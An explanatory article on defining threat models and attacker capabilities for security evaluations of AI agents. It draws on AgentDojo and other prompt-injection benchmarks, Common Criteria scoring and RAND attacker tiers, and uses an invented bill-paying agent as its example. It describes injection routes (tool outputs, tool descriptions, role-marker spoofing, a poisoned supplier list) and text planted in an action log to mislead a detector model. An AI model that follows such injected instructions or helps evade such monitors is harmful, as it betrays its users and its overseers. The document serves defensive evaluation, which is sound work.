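# Choosing attacker capabilities when evaluating the security of AI systems

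## What a threat model states, and why the attacker must be limited

In a security evaluation of an AI system, the evaluator plays the attacker and tries to make the system do harm, for instance by getting an email assistant to forward private files to a stranger. Before the test starts, the evaluator has to specify what the attacker wants, knows about the system and can do to it. These assumptions make up the threat model. Strictly speaking, any security claim based on the test holds only under these assumptions.

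*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, chiefly image classifiers. It divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and later work builds on this division. In the email case, the attacker's goal might be to get the files to an outside address. The attacker's knowledge might include the names of the functions that the assistant can call, and the attacker's capabilities might include sending the user a message that the assistant will open.

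An attacker's knowledge is distinct from their capability, though the two are easy to confuse. Knowing the name of the function that sends mail does not let an attacker call it. An attacker may be able to study a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) but have no way to change the copy the victim runs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in models that predict the consequences of actions, draws this distinction between two published attacks. One uses a model's internals to compute misleading images but leaves the model unchanged, while the other tampers with the model. The survey uses six headings instead of three, including the stage of the system's life at which the attacker strikes and whether the effect survives a later update.

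### Why write it down

The simpler of the two reasons Carlini and colleagues give is that a threat model specifies who the defence is for, and therefore what the tester should measure. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A test that also counts harmless programs flagged as malicious would then include errors that don't matter to the maker.

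Their other reason applies even when no real attacker is in view. A scientific claim must be one that an experiment could contradict, and without a threat model, a claim about a defence tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a company announces that its filter makes an assistant secure. If a tester gets a malicious email through, the company can reply that it never meant that sort of email, and it can dismiss any other result the same way. Or the tester can steal an administrator's password, read the files directly and declare the filter broken, although the same attack would work against any other filter. Writing down the attacker's limits prevents both, so it constrains critics as well as defenders. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes to an image of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, an attack that stays within a different limit, such as a cap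 on the change to any single pixel, may show that the defence has little practical use, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that people can observe that a system is insecure when it fails, but can never observe that it is secure, because it may still fail later. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password is safe. If security goals are stated, a tester can check whether a system meets them. The claim that meeting those goals is enough to prevent harm can then be refuted by a single system that meets them all and is still harmed, which happens when an attacker does something the threat model does not cover.

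If a threat model wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will eventually expose the mistake. No observation will expose the opposite mistake, assuming an ability that attackers lack, because the absence of such attacks so far does not prove that none will occur. So on Herley's account, the list of feared abilities only grows, and the defences grow with it. If an evaluator grants an ability "to be safe", later experience is unlikely ever to give a reason to remove it.

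### Why the attacker needs limits

Carlini and colleagues note that an unconstrained attacker could, for example, flip bits in an image classifier's weights, corrupt the pipeline that feeds it data, plant a hidden trigger in training, or change a picture so heavily that it shows something else. Similarly, an attacker who can rewrite a language model's weights doesn't need to get past a filter that scans incoming text for malicious instructions. They can make the model leak files whenever a user asks about the weather, and the question contains nothing malicious for the filter to detect. A good filter and a useless one would both fail against this attacker, so the evaluator knows the result before running the test.

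For image classifiers the point has an exact form. One common measure of robustness is the worst-case loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here x is an input and y its correct label, f is the model, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each input, the attacker picks the altered version x′ that makes L largest, provided that its distance D from the original stays below ε. The measure is the average of these largest values of L over inputs. The number ε is the attacker's capability. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog while the label remained "cat". Even a perfect classifier would then be marked wrong for answering "dog".

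The rest of this section is about agents, which have no equally simple distance to bound. Their threat models instead limit the attacker by naming the parts of the system the attacker can access.

### How an agent works, and how a benchmark tests one

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model. The model's output may contain a call to a tool, such as a function that searches a mailbox, fetches a web page or makes a payment. The program runs the call and puts the result into the next prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes much of the security problem to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Someone who can write a web page or an email that the agent will read can therefore include instructions that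 the model may follow, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user whose task the agent was doing.

The taxonomy classifies the ability behind this attack as "resource control", which is control over the documents and pages a model takes in while running, and distinguishes it from "model control", which is control over the model's parameters. Most agent evaluations give the attacker resource control but not model control. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the threat model now standard in the field, in which the attacker controls at least one untrusted source of text, knows the system's design and can revise the attack, but controls neither the weights nor the layer that enforces the rules. *AgentSecBench* (2026) also puts the benchmark's scoring code off limits,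 because an attacker who could edit the scores, like one who could edit the weights, could win any test.

Many of the measurements come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own tools and stored state. The workspace's state is an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive filled with invented data.

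A test case pairs two tasks. The user task is an honest request, such as asking how many appointments there are today. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. The benchmark software turns that goal into a piece of text and inserts it at a marked spot where an outsider could plausibly have written and where the agent will look during the user task, such as the description of a calendar entry for the appointments question. After the agent runs, one function checks whether the user got what they asked for and another checks whether the attacker did, mainly by inspecting the state of the simulated world, such as whether an email was sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

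Each user task is paired with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9, which makes 629 cases in total, although *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Evaluations also need to report how many user tasks the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score.

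In 2024 the benchmark's attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases. The standard attack, a message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's, has since become much less effective. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested it on two current models without a defence, using 20 pairs of tasks per model in the banking setting, and it never succeeded. The sample is small, but a zero success rate on this attack is no longer much evidence that a defence works. Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator set out to show.

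### Choosing the claim before the attacker

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from the decision that the evaluation will inform and deriving the threat model from it. Carlini and colleagues had made a similar point about motives, naming three for studying robustness. The first is to stop a real adversary, such as someone trying to fool a spam detector without access to its model. The second is to learn how badly a system can fail, using an attacker to search for failures. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an adversary looking for it may find it. The third is to measure how far machine perception still falls short of human perception. A researcher studying the spam detector can reasonably deny the attacker the model's weights, but one studying the worst-case behavior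 of a self-driving car's vision cannot justify that limit in the same way.

Someone testing an agent is usually evaluating one of four claims: that a defence holds, that an attack works, that one system is safer than another, or that a deployment is acceptable.

To show that a defence holds, an evaluator needs to test it against the strongest attacker the threat model allows, including one who has studied the defence. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, calls defensive claims "implicitly universal", meaning that they cover every attack within the limits, including those nobody has tried. Success against a fixed attack is weak evidence for such a claim. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the defence PIGuard reduced the standard attack's success rate on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but an adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

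The right attacker to assume also depends on which part of the system is meant to provide the defence. In *aiAuthZ*, the defence is a gateway outside the model that checks each tool call. It blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but the attack success rate was already zero without it, so that measure could not show any benefit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the model is already compromised. Its test harness inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so only the enforcement layer can stop it. Across AgentDojo's four settings, 18 attacks still succeeded, but none of them were attempts to exfiltrate data. The assumption is harsh but has some basis, since the paper cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models gave in at least occasionally. The attacker is still limited, because it cannot tamper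 with the enforcement layer. *Conflux* (2026) states the general rule that a benchmark of model behaviour cannot establish what a system would permit if the model behaved arbitrarily.

One success is enough to show that an attack works, provided that the attacker has only abilities a real one could have. Zhang writes that such claims "need only be existential" and complains that researchers exploit this by testing under favourable conditions. For instance, attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's updates often look strongest when each update comes from a single example. Wang and colleagues add that an attack paper should not claim consequences beyond those it demonstrated. A paper that shows only that an attack distorts what a robot's model predicts should not claim that the attack makes the robot crash.

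A comparison between two systems needs the same attacker for both, on every route that matters. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures showing that, within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Such a ranking may not hold for other routes of attack. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description. Moving the text from the output to the description reversed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models. The attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. Testing only tool outputs, as is usual, did not hide a weakness that large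 in most models; for the median model, it understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. But a buyer who compared Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 on that test alone would have chosen Gemini 3 Flash, which did far worse when the text was in the tool's description.

To judge a deployment acceptable, an evaluator must identify the attackers it will plausibly face and estimate how much harm each could do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates such an argument for harmful use by a system's own users. It treats the system as safe in a given operating environment if the system does not raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold. Results from one deployment transfer poorly to another. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 found no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment.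 In a graphical environment with safeguards on, the attacker had broken through by the 200th attempt 57.1% of the time. *JevBreak* (2026), a study of models that make decisions from submitted evidence, accordingly recommends testing the exact task, model version and surrounding software, and repeating the tests after every update.

An average success rate can also hide differences between attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a mean success rate of 57% across five injection tasks tried on an agent. One task was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was downloading and running a malicious script. The 57% alone is of little use in deciding whether to deploy that agent. A favourable comparison isn't enough for that decision either. An attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts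 was the best result in its table, but a bank might still find it far too high for an agent that can move money.

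## Listing what an attacker could do and rating what each ability costs

For example, a company might let an AI agent pay its bills. Suppliers email their bills to a shared mailbox. The agent reads each bill, looks up the sender on a list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts, and calls a payment tool that tells the bank to pay. After every tool call, the program that runs the agent records the time, the amount, the account paid, the bill's reference line (up to 140 characters) and the model's stated reason in an action log. Each evening, a detector (a second language model) reads the day's entries and alerts an accountant to any payment that looks wrong. The attacker wants the agent to send money to an account they control, and wants to withdraw it before the detector raises an alert.

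It helps to start from a diagram of the system, because a tester who works from memory tends to list the attacks they have read about. For an AI system that pays bills, most testers would think first of a bill with hidden instructions in it, and fewer would think of the supplier list, the log or the company that sold the payment tool.

### Drawing up the list

The evaluator draws a box for everything that holds or processes data and an arrow for every data flow between boxes. The diagram should include flows that people might not think of as input. For example, the payment tool's description goes into the model's prompt, and so does the bank's reply after each payment.

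Beside each box the evaluator notes who can write to it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes six kinds of actor, which make a usable checklist: the developer, the operator who configures the agent, the user, other agents, the suppliers of models and software, and the "environment", which covers anyone whose text the agent might read. For the bill-paying agent the notes might look like this:

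| Place | Who can write to it directly | Whose text can also end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who has the address | – |
| Supplier list | Purchasing clerks | Suppliers, who ask the clerks for changes |
| Payment tool's code and description | The software vendor, the company's engineers | – |
| Bank's replies | The bank | The payee, who chose the name on the account |
| Action log | The program that runs the agent, server administrators | Anyone who sends a bill, through the reference line |
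| Detector's instructions | The security team | – |

The last column is easy to leave out. Any outsider can get a sentence into the log by typing it in a bill's reference line, even though outsiders have no account on the server that holds it.

One entry per box may still be too coarse, because a single tool response can mix text from several parties. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, give the example of an agent that has to order from the highest-rated restaurant in a listing. The delivery platform supplies the ratings, and each restaurant supplies its own descriptive tags. A restaurant rated 3.9 claims in its tags that the platform rates it 4.9, and the agent orders from it instead of a rival rated 4.5. An evaluator who noted only that "the platform" writes the listing would have missed this attack. Kariyappa and colleagues let their attacker change only one component of one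 tool response, and it must be one that an outside party could plausibly write to, such as a merchant's product data or the body of an email. For any entry on the list, the evaluator should likewise be able to name the outsider and explain how their text gets there.

After noting who can write to each part of the system, the evaluator can draw the trust boundary, which separates the parts they assume the attacker cannot alter from the parts the attacker can influence. An evaluator who draws it earlier tends to place it wherever suits the defence, for example by treating the log as safe because the detector depends on it. Chu observes that the monitoring layer of an agent system relies on the logs being faithful. That assumption may be reasonable, but the diagram should show it as a choice.

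The drawing should include the test software too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that the AgentDojo benchmark's default runner was itself open to injection. For over 60% of the pairs of user task and attacker's task, they could make an attack succeed before the agent had done anything. They left such attacks out of their results because their success has nothing to do with the model.

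Every arrow that crosses the boundary becomes a candidate capability. Each capability should be described specifically enough for two testers to build the same attack from it. "Can influence the log" is too vague, but "can place up to 140 characters of chosen text in a log entry by sending a bill" and "can delete log entries after the program has written them" are both testable. Unlikely candidates stay on the list for now, because whether to grant them is a separate decision.

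The drawing leaves out some abilities that matter. An attacker could rent the same model, build a copy of the agent and practise on it for two weeks. No arrow represents this because it doesn't involve the company's system. The drawing also doesn't show what an attacker knows, how often they can try or what they learn from each failure.

### Eight scales instead of one

People often call an attacker "strong" or "weak", but an attacker can be strong in one respect and weak in another. These scales cover most of the differences that matter for agents:

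| Scale | Weak end | Strong end |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and share of content | One short field | Everything the agent reads |
| Model access | None | The weights |
| Knowledge of the particular task | The general kind of work | The exact request and data |
| Feedback | None | The model's reasoning and the defence's verdict after each try |
| Number of attempts | One | Thousands |
| Computing power and skill | One person typing | Specialists with a large cluster |
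| Persistence | A single interaction | A change that outlasts the session, or sits in the weights |
| Internal privileges | None | Administrator |

The attacker that Kariyappa and colleagues used shows why one label is not enough. It is near the weak end on surface, with a single component of a single response, but at the strong end on feedback, because it reads the reasoning of the target agent and any active defence and revises its text after each failure. It succeeded in 84.7% of cases on average across six sets of tasks against undefended agents built on Gemma 4 31B, so its small surface did not make it weak. But that figure would be a poor estimate of the chances of someone who sends a fraudulent bill to a real company, because they see only whether the money arrives.

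Small details of the attack surface can decide a result. Edelman and colleagues tested an attack in which part of a tool's output imitates the markers that separate different speakers' messages in the text a model reads. If the attack works, the model treats the attacker's words as a new request from the user. A model may refuse some requests no matter who makes them, so they first had the real user make each request, then measured how often the model complied when the same request came through the injection.

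In their main test, on AgentDojo's workspace tasks, the attacker's characters reached the model unaltered. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected tasks and 28.6% of the same tasks when the user asked, so it followed the injection about as often as it followed the user. GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% and 49.8%, respectively. They then tried AgentDojo's default output format, YAML, which escapes characters that have a special function, such as line breaks, by replacing them with harmless codes. GPT-5.4 still followed the injection 86.6% as often as it followed the user, but the attack did not work on Opus 5. When they switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the attack worked on both models. GPT-5.4 followed the injection 82.6% as often as it followed the user, and Opus 5 did so 83.6% as often.

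In all three tests the attacker "can write text into a tool's output", but an evaluator of Opus 5 would have recorded a failed attack with the default format and a serious weakness with JSON. Escaping doesn't fully explain the difference, because the JSON version also escaped characters. The list entry therefore needs to specify the output format and which characters it leaves unchanged, copied from the real product where there is one.

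*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* treats model access and task knowledge as independent. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients (how the output shifts as the input changes), while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A single-task attacker knows the exact user request and the state of the environment, down to file names. A task-universal attacker knows only what kind of work the agent does, and needs one text that succeeds across many requests. For example, a stranger who bills the company might have downloaded the agent's model, if its weights are public, without knowing which other bills are in the mailbox that day.

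The experiments in that study also show that an attack with more access can succeed less often. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, a white-box method succeeded in 24.1% of cases and a black-box method in 45.2%. Having the weights cannot make an attacker weaker, since they could ignore them and run the black-box method. But the two methods differed in skill as well as access. The white-box method used gradients to replace pieces of the injected text, and its optimisation was unstable with a reasonable amount of compute. The black-box method used GPT-5 to write and revise its injections. On a list of capabilities, "white-box" describes the access an attacker has, and a low success rate beside it may only mean that the tester used that access badly.

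In the same experiments, attackers lost little by not knowing the task, since universal injections worked as well as task-specific ones or better. Lacking access to the target model hurt them far more, because injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An evaluator should therefore record which model the attacker can access, since having the weights of a different model may help very little.

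Attempts and feedback are separate permissions, though each makes the other more valuable. An attacker who can send a thousand bills but never learns what happened to any of them can only vary the wording blindly. Skill also matters, even when the attacker is a program. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, more capable attacking models wrote more effective injections, though safety-trained ones sometimes refused to write any.

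For persistence, Chu sorts attacks by the time between planting something and the harm it does. The harm may follow within one call to the model, later in the same session, or in a later session that reads what an earlier one stored. In a fourth class, the cause lies in the model's weights or training data, or in slow drift with no planted text. Attacks that span sessions are hard to detect because the planting resembles an ordinary write, the harm follows an ordinary read, and no single session contains both. For example, if a false account number is planted on the supplier list, the agent looks up the supplier in a later session and pays the account shown, as it was designed to do.

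Internal privileges need their own scale because money and skill can only partly substitute for them. For example, a junior administrator with no budget may be able to delete a log entry that a skilled outsider could not reach in a month. Chu separates outsiders, who can only add content that the agent may read, from people with limited legitimate access and from people who can compromise a component before the company installs it.

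### Points for an attack: the Common Criteria

The scales describe an ability without indicating how hard it is to get. Evaluators of conventional IT products have a standard way to estimate that. Common Criteria (2022), the evaluation method of an international standard for certifying such products, rates an attack by its "attack potential", a total of points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
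|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; for up to two, three, four, five or six months, 7, 10, 13, 15 or 17 respectively; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
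| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A developer shares "restricted" knowledge with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps "sensitive" knowledge within particular teams, and limits "critical" knowledge to a few individuals. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product they need. It is rated easy if they need less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if they need at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If the window is too short for the attack to work, the evaluator gives no points and treats the attack as impossible in that setting.

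The total falls into one of five bands: Basic (0 to 9), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A developer claims resistance up to a certain band, and one successful attack in or below that band refutes the claim. For example, a successful attack rated at 21 points refutes a claim of resistance to High, though the product may still count as resistant to Moderate.

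The standard's own worked example is a terminal that asks for a pass number of four to six digits. The terminal rejects repeated digits and runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which gives

$$10\times 9\times 8\times 7 - 14 = 5026$$

possibilities, because 14 of the 5040 arrangements are rising or falling runs. The terminal locks for an hour at the sixth wrong guess but resets its count after five minutes, so a careful attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average they need 2513 guesses, which takes about 42 hours. That is more than a day but less than a week (1 point). A layman can do it (0) with public knowledge (0) and ordinary equipment (0), and because nobody controls access to the terminals, the window of opportunity adds nothing (0). The total is 1. Oddly, the document then describes this score as below Basic, although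 its own table puts everything from 0 to 9 in Basic.

The rating depends on the limit on guesses that the attacker really faces, which may differ from the one the designers intended, as it did with the terminal. Evaluators of AI systems likewise have to work out or measure the real limit. A cap on rejected bills per sender, for instance, does little if the attacker can use a new address for each bill.

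Other parts of the method fit less well. The basic calculation assumes that an attack either works or doesn't. It leaves out reliance on luck, though an evaluator may adjust a rating for it and explain why. The table has no natural place for an injection that succeeds 8% of the time, so evaluators should report its success rate next to its points. The method also assigns no points for motivation. Common Criteria discusses motivation at length and concludes that, except at the extremes, the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from it.

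Another problem is combining the time to find an attack with the time to use it. An expert may need weeks to find a working injection, but anyone can then paste the text into an email. The smartcard version of the method scores the two phases separately. In slides comparing it with the general method, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, lists up to 6 points for the time needed to identify an attack and up to 10 for the time needed to exploit it. GlobalPlatform also describes attacks that scale across connected devices as catastrophic. An injection that works on every customer of one agent product comes close to that case, and an evaluator of such a product would do well to score the two phases separately.

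Common Criteria says that its numbers are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. Common Criteria (2025) collects corrections to the 2022 text, so anyone seeking a certificate needs both documents. In an AI evaluation outside Common Criteria, the total probably matters less than the five separate judgments, which a reader can dispute one at a time.

### Tiers of attacker: RAND

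The US research organisation RAND starts from the attacker instead of the attack. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts operations to steal a model's weights into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same definitions to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI progress.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
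|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access to the target; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
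| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each tier includes the abilities of the ones below it. With the help of outside experts, RAND then rated 38 ways to obtain a model's weights from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each tier. A rating is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company, so the chance that somebody succeeds is higher if many groups try. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A developer who wants protection only up to OC3 can skip the defences against those eight.

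Putting attackers on a single scale makes it easier for a company and a regulator to agree on a target, but it loses information. The third tier contains both a ten-person criminal group with a million dollars and a disgruntled employee with no budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that they group the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. This grouping makes sense for planning a budget, but a tester still has to choose which of the two attackers to simulate.

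Budgets can also mislead. A method of breaking into a web browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND points out that a state that already owns one can reuse it for very little, so an operation with a smaller budget could still use it. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. The value of an asset is therefore a poor guide to the lowest tier of attacker that can reach it.

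RAND left out prompt injection that does not let an attacker run code, because it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. An evaluator of the bill-paying agent can reuse RAND's descriptions of attackers, but not its feasibility scores.

### Rating the bill-paying agent

The table below rates seven capabilities against the invented company, with log tampering rated twice for two different attackers. The points measure how hard each capability is to get, and are listed in the order time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. The ratings rest on a few assumptions. Anyone can rent the agent's model from its developer, but only staff and contractors know the agent's prompt. Clerks log in to edit the supplier list. The log sits on a company server where administrators can change it, but the agent has no tool for changing it.

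| Capability | How long the effect lasts | Inside access | Points | Band | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a bill as a stranger | One bill | None | 0+0+0+0+0 = 0 | Basic | OC1 |
| Place chosen text in the log through a bill | As long as the entry exists | None | 1+3+3+0+0 = 7 | Basic | OC1 |
| Rehearse on a copy of the agent | Until the company changes the agent | None | 2+3+3+0+0 = 8 | Basic | OC2 |
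| Send a bill from a real supplier's mailbox | Until the supplier notices | None at the company | 2+3+3+1+0 = 9 | Basic | OC2 |
| Alter or delete log entries, as an administrator | Permanent | Already has it | 0+3+7+0+0 = 10 | Enhanced-Basic | OC3 |
| Change an account number on the supplier list | Every later payment to that supplier | A clerk's login | 4+3+3+1+0 = 11 | Enhanced-Basic | OC2 |
| Rewrite the payment tool's description | Every payment until someone notices | The vendor's release system | 10+6+3+1+0 = 20 | High | OC3 |
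| Alter or delete log entries, as an outsider | Permanent | An administrator's account | 7+6+7+1+0 = 21 | High | OC3 |

On the eight scales, the stranger who sends a bill controls all of one email and nothing else in the mailbox. They can query the model but don't have its weights, they know roughly what the agent does, and they learn only whether money arrives. They can try many times, though each try might trigger an alert. They need almost no computing power, leave nothing behind for later sessions and have no privileges. Since sending an email is free, evaluators have no good reason to omit this ability when they test the agent.

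Rehearsal moves no money by itself, and a list drawn only from the system diagram would omit it. But it changes the stranger's position on two scales. On their own copy, they can see every reply the model gives and try thousands of times without alerting an accountant. A test that allows the stranger's bill but not rehearsal therefore has a much weaker attacker, with a difference of 8 points.

"Log tampering" could mean two rather different abilities. The first is placing text in an entry through a bill's reference line, which scores 7 points. The record stays accurate because the bill did contain that text, but the detector is a language model and might follow instructions in it. The second is altering or deleting entries, which makes the record false. An outsider would need an administrator's account to do this, and getting one might take up to two months (7) and an expert (6). They would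 also need to know where the log is and how the program writes it, which only the IT team knows (7), and then have less than a day of access (1) with ordinary tools (0). These points total 21, in the High band.

For one of the company's own administrators, the same act takes a few minutes (0), proficiency (3), unlimited access (0) and ordinary tools (0). The 7 points for knowledge still apply because they reflect how closely the company guards the information, not whether this person already has it. The total is 10, which rates only as Enhanced-Basic. Both attackers fall in OC3, so the tier alone doesn't distinguish them. A list that gave log tampering one rating without naming the attacker would be wrong for at least one of them.

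Real attacks combine abilities. Under Common Criteria, the times for a combination add up, but the highest level of expertise or knowledge needed counts only once. For example, a thief might break into a supplier's mailbox and also use a clerk's login to change that supplier's account number. The bill would then pass every check the agent makes, so the thief would need no injection. Two weeks plus a month is under two months (7 points), and adding proficiency (3), restricted knowledge (3) and easy access (1) gives 14, which is Moderate. Simply adding the rows would give 20, which is High.

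Ratings also go out of date when someone changes the system. Suppose an engineer gives the agent a general file tool so that it can save copies of bills, and the tool can also edit the log. An outsider can now change the log without an administrator's account, using a bill with text that gets the model to edit the file. Two weeks of preparation (2), proficiency (3) and knowledge of where the log is (7) add up to 12 points instead of 21. If the model can find the log by itself, the total drops to 5.

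## What published benchmarks let the attacker do

Someone testing the bill-paying agent would probably start from a published benchmark, whose designers have already decided what the attacker can do. Those decisions differ considerably, even among benchmarks that report the same metric, attack success rate.

The table below compares AgentDojo with five other benchmarks. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests tool-calling agents, as AgentDojo does, but also lets the attacker add tools, insert text into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's prompt, and poison the agent's memory. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that browse copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that read a website and then act on the user's own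 computer, for instance by installing software. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduces the b3 benchmark, which attacks single calls to a model instead of whole agents. *AutoDojo* reuses AgentDojo's simulated settings but has an attacker who revises the attack text.

| Benchmark | Attacker can write to | Attacker knows | Feedback and tries | Ruled out | Stated reason |
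|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Marked spots in the output of tools the user's task needs | Which spots the task will reach; the user's and model's names | None; one fixed text per case | Changes to the rest of the data | Outsiders could realistically write there |
| ASB | Their own tools, both prompts, the agent's memory | Often the user's information and prompts | None; fixed templates | The model's internals | Each route could exist in practice |
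| WASP | New issues, posts and comments | The user's goal, in the main tests | None; one hand-written text per case | Page layout, pop-ups, other people's comments, the agent's internals | Ordinary users of a trusted site can do no more |
| RedTeamCUA | Forum comments, chat messages, shared files | Not the user's request, though the text anticipates it | None; one text per case | Pop-ups, page layout, the user's request, the agent's prompts and weights | Real sites control who can change what |
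| b3 | Part of the text that a model receives in one call | The scenario | Players of a game adapted their attacks, which then stay fixed | Flaws in ordinary software; attacks that need several calls | Models can be compared apart from the software around them |
| AutoDojo | The injected text on at least one outside surface | Families of defence, but not the defence in use or the user's request | The number of successes; six new texts per target | Weights, gradients, any view of the agent or its defence | Anyone who can post text and rent a model can do this |

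Two other recent benchmarks change the tasks or the attacker. AgentDyn, which *AutoDojo* also uses, has 560 cases set in software development, shopping and everyday assistance. Its tasks are more open-ended than AgentDojo's, but its attack text is just as fixed. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2026) covers agents that find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. Its 12 types of attack include giving a tool a name that collides with another tool's and hiding instructions in a tool's description. This attacker resembles the software vendor in the bill-paying example more than the stranger who sends a bill.

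### AgentDojo: fixed text at set points

AgentDojo puts the attack text in the marked spots that appear in the outputs of the tool calls that solve the user's task, so an agent that does the task properly will read the attack. In real use, an outsider who plants instructions in a hotel review cannot know whether the agent will ever open it. The benchmark's success rate therefore estimates how often an attack works once the agent has read it. To estimate how often an attack would succeed in use, an evaluator would also need to know how often agents come across such text.

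The standard text is made to look like a message from the user, addressed to the model by name and signed with the user's name. Debenedetti and colleagues tested how much these names matter on GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases with both correct names and in 45.8% with "the model" and "the user" in their place. A wrong user name cut the rate to 23.2%, and a wrong model name cut it to 23.7%. An attacker who doesn't know the names would therefore do better to leave them out than to guess, and would succeed almost as often as one who knows them.

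AgentDojo doesn't limit the length or format of the attacker's text, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among the things to improve. The standard text runs to more than 200 characters before the attacker's goal is added, so it would not fit in the 140-character reference line of a bill. The attacker may also be weaker than a real one, because AgentDojo doesn't let it influence where its text appears in a tool's output. A real attacker sometimes can, for instance when a tool sorts its results by date, and text near the end of the output worked best, with success rates of up to 70%.

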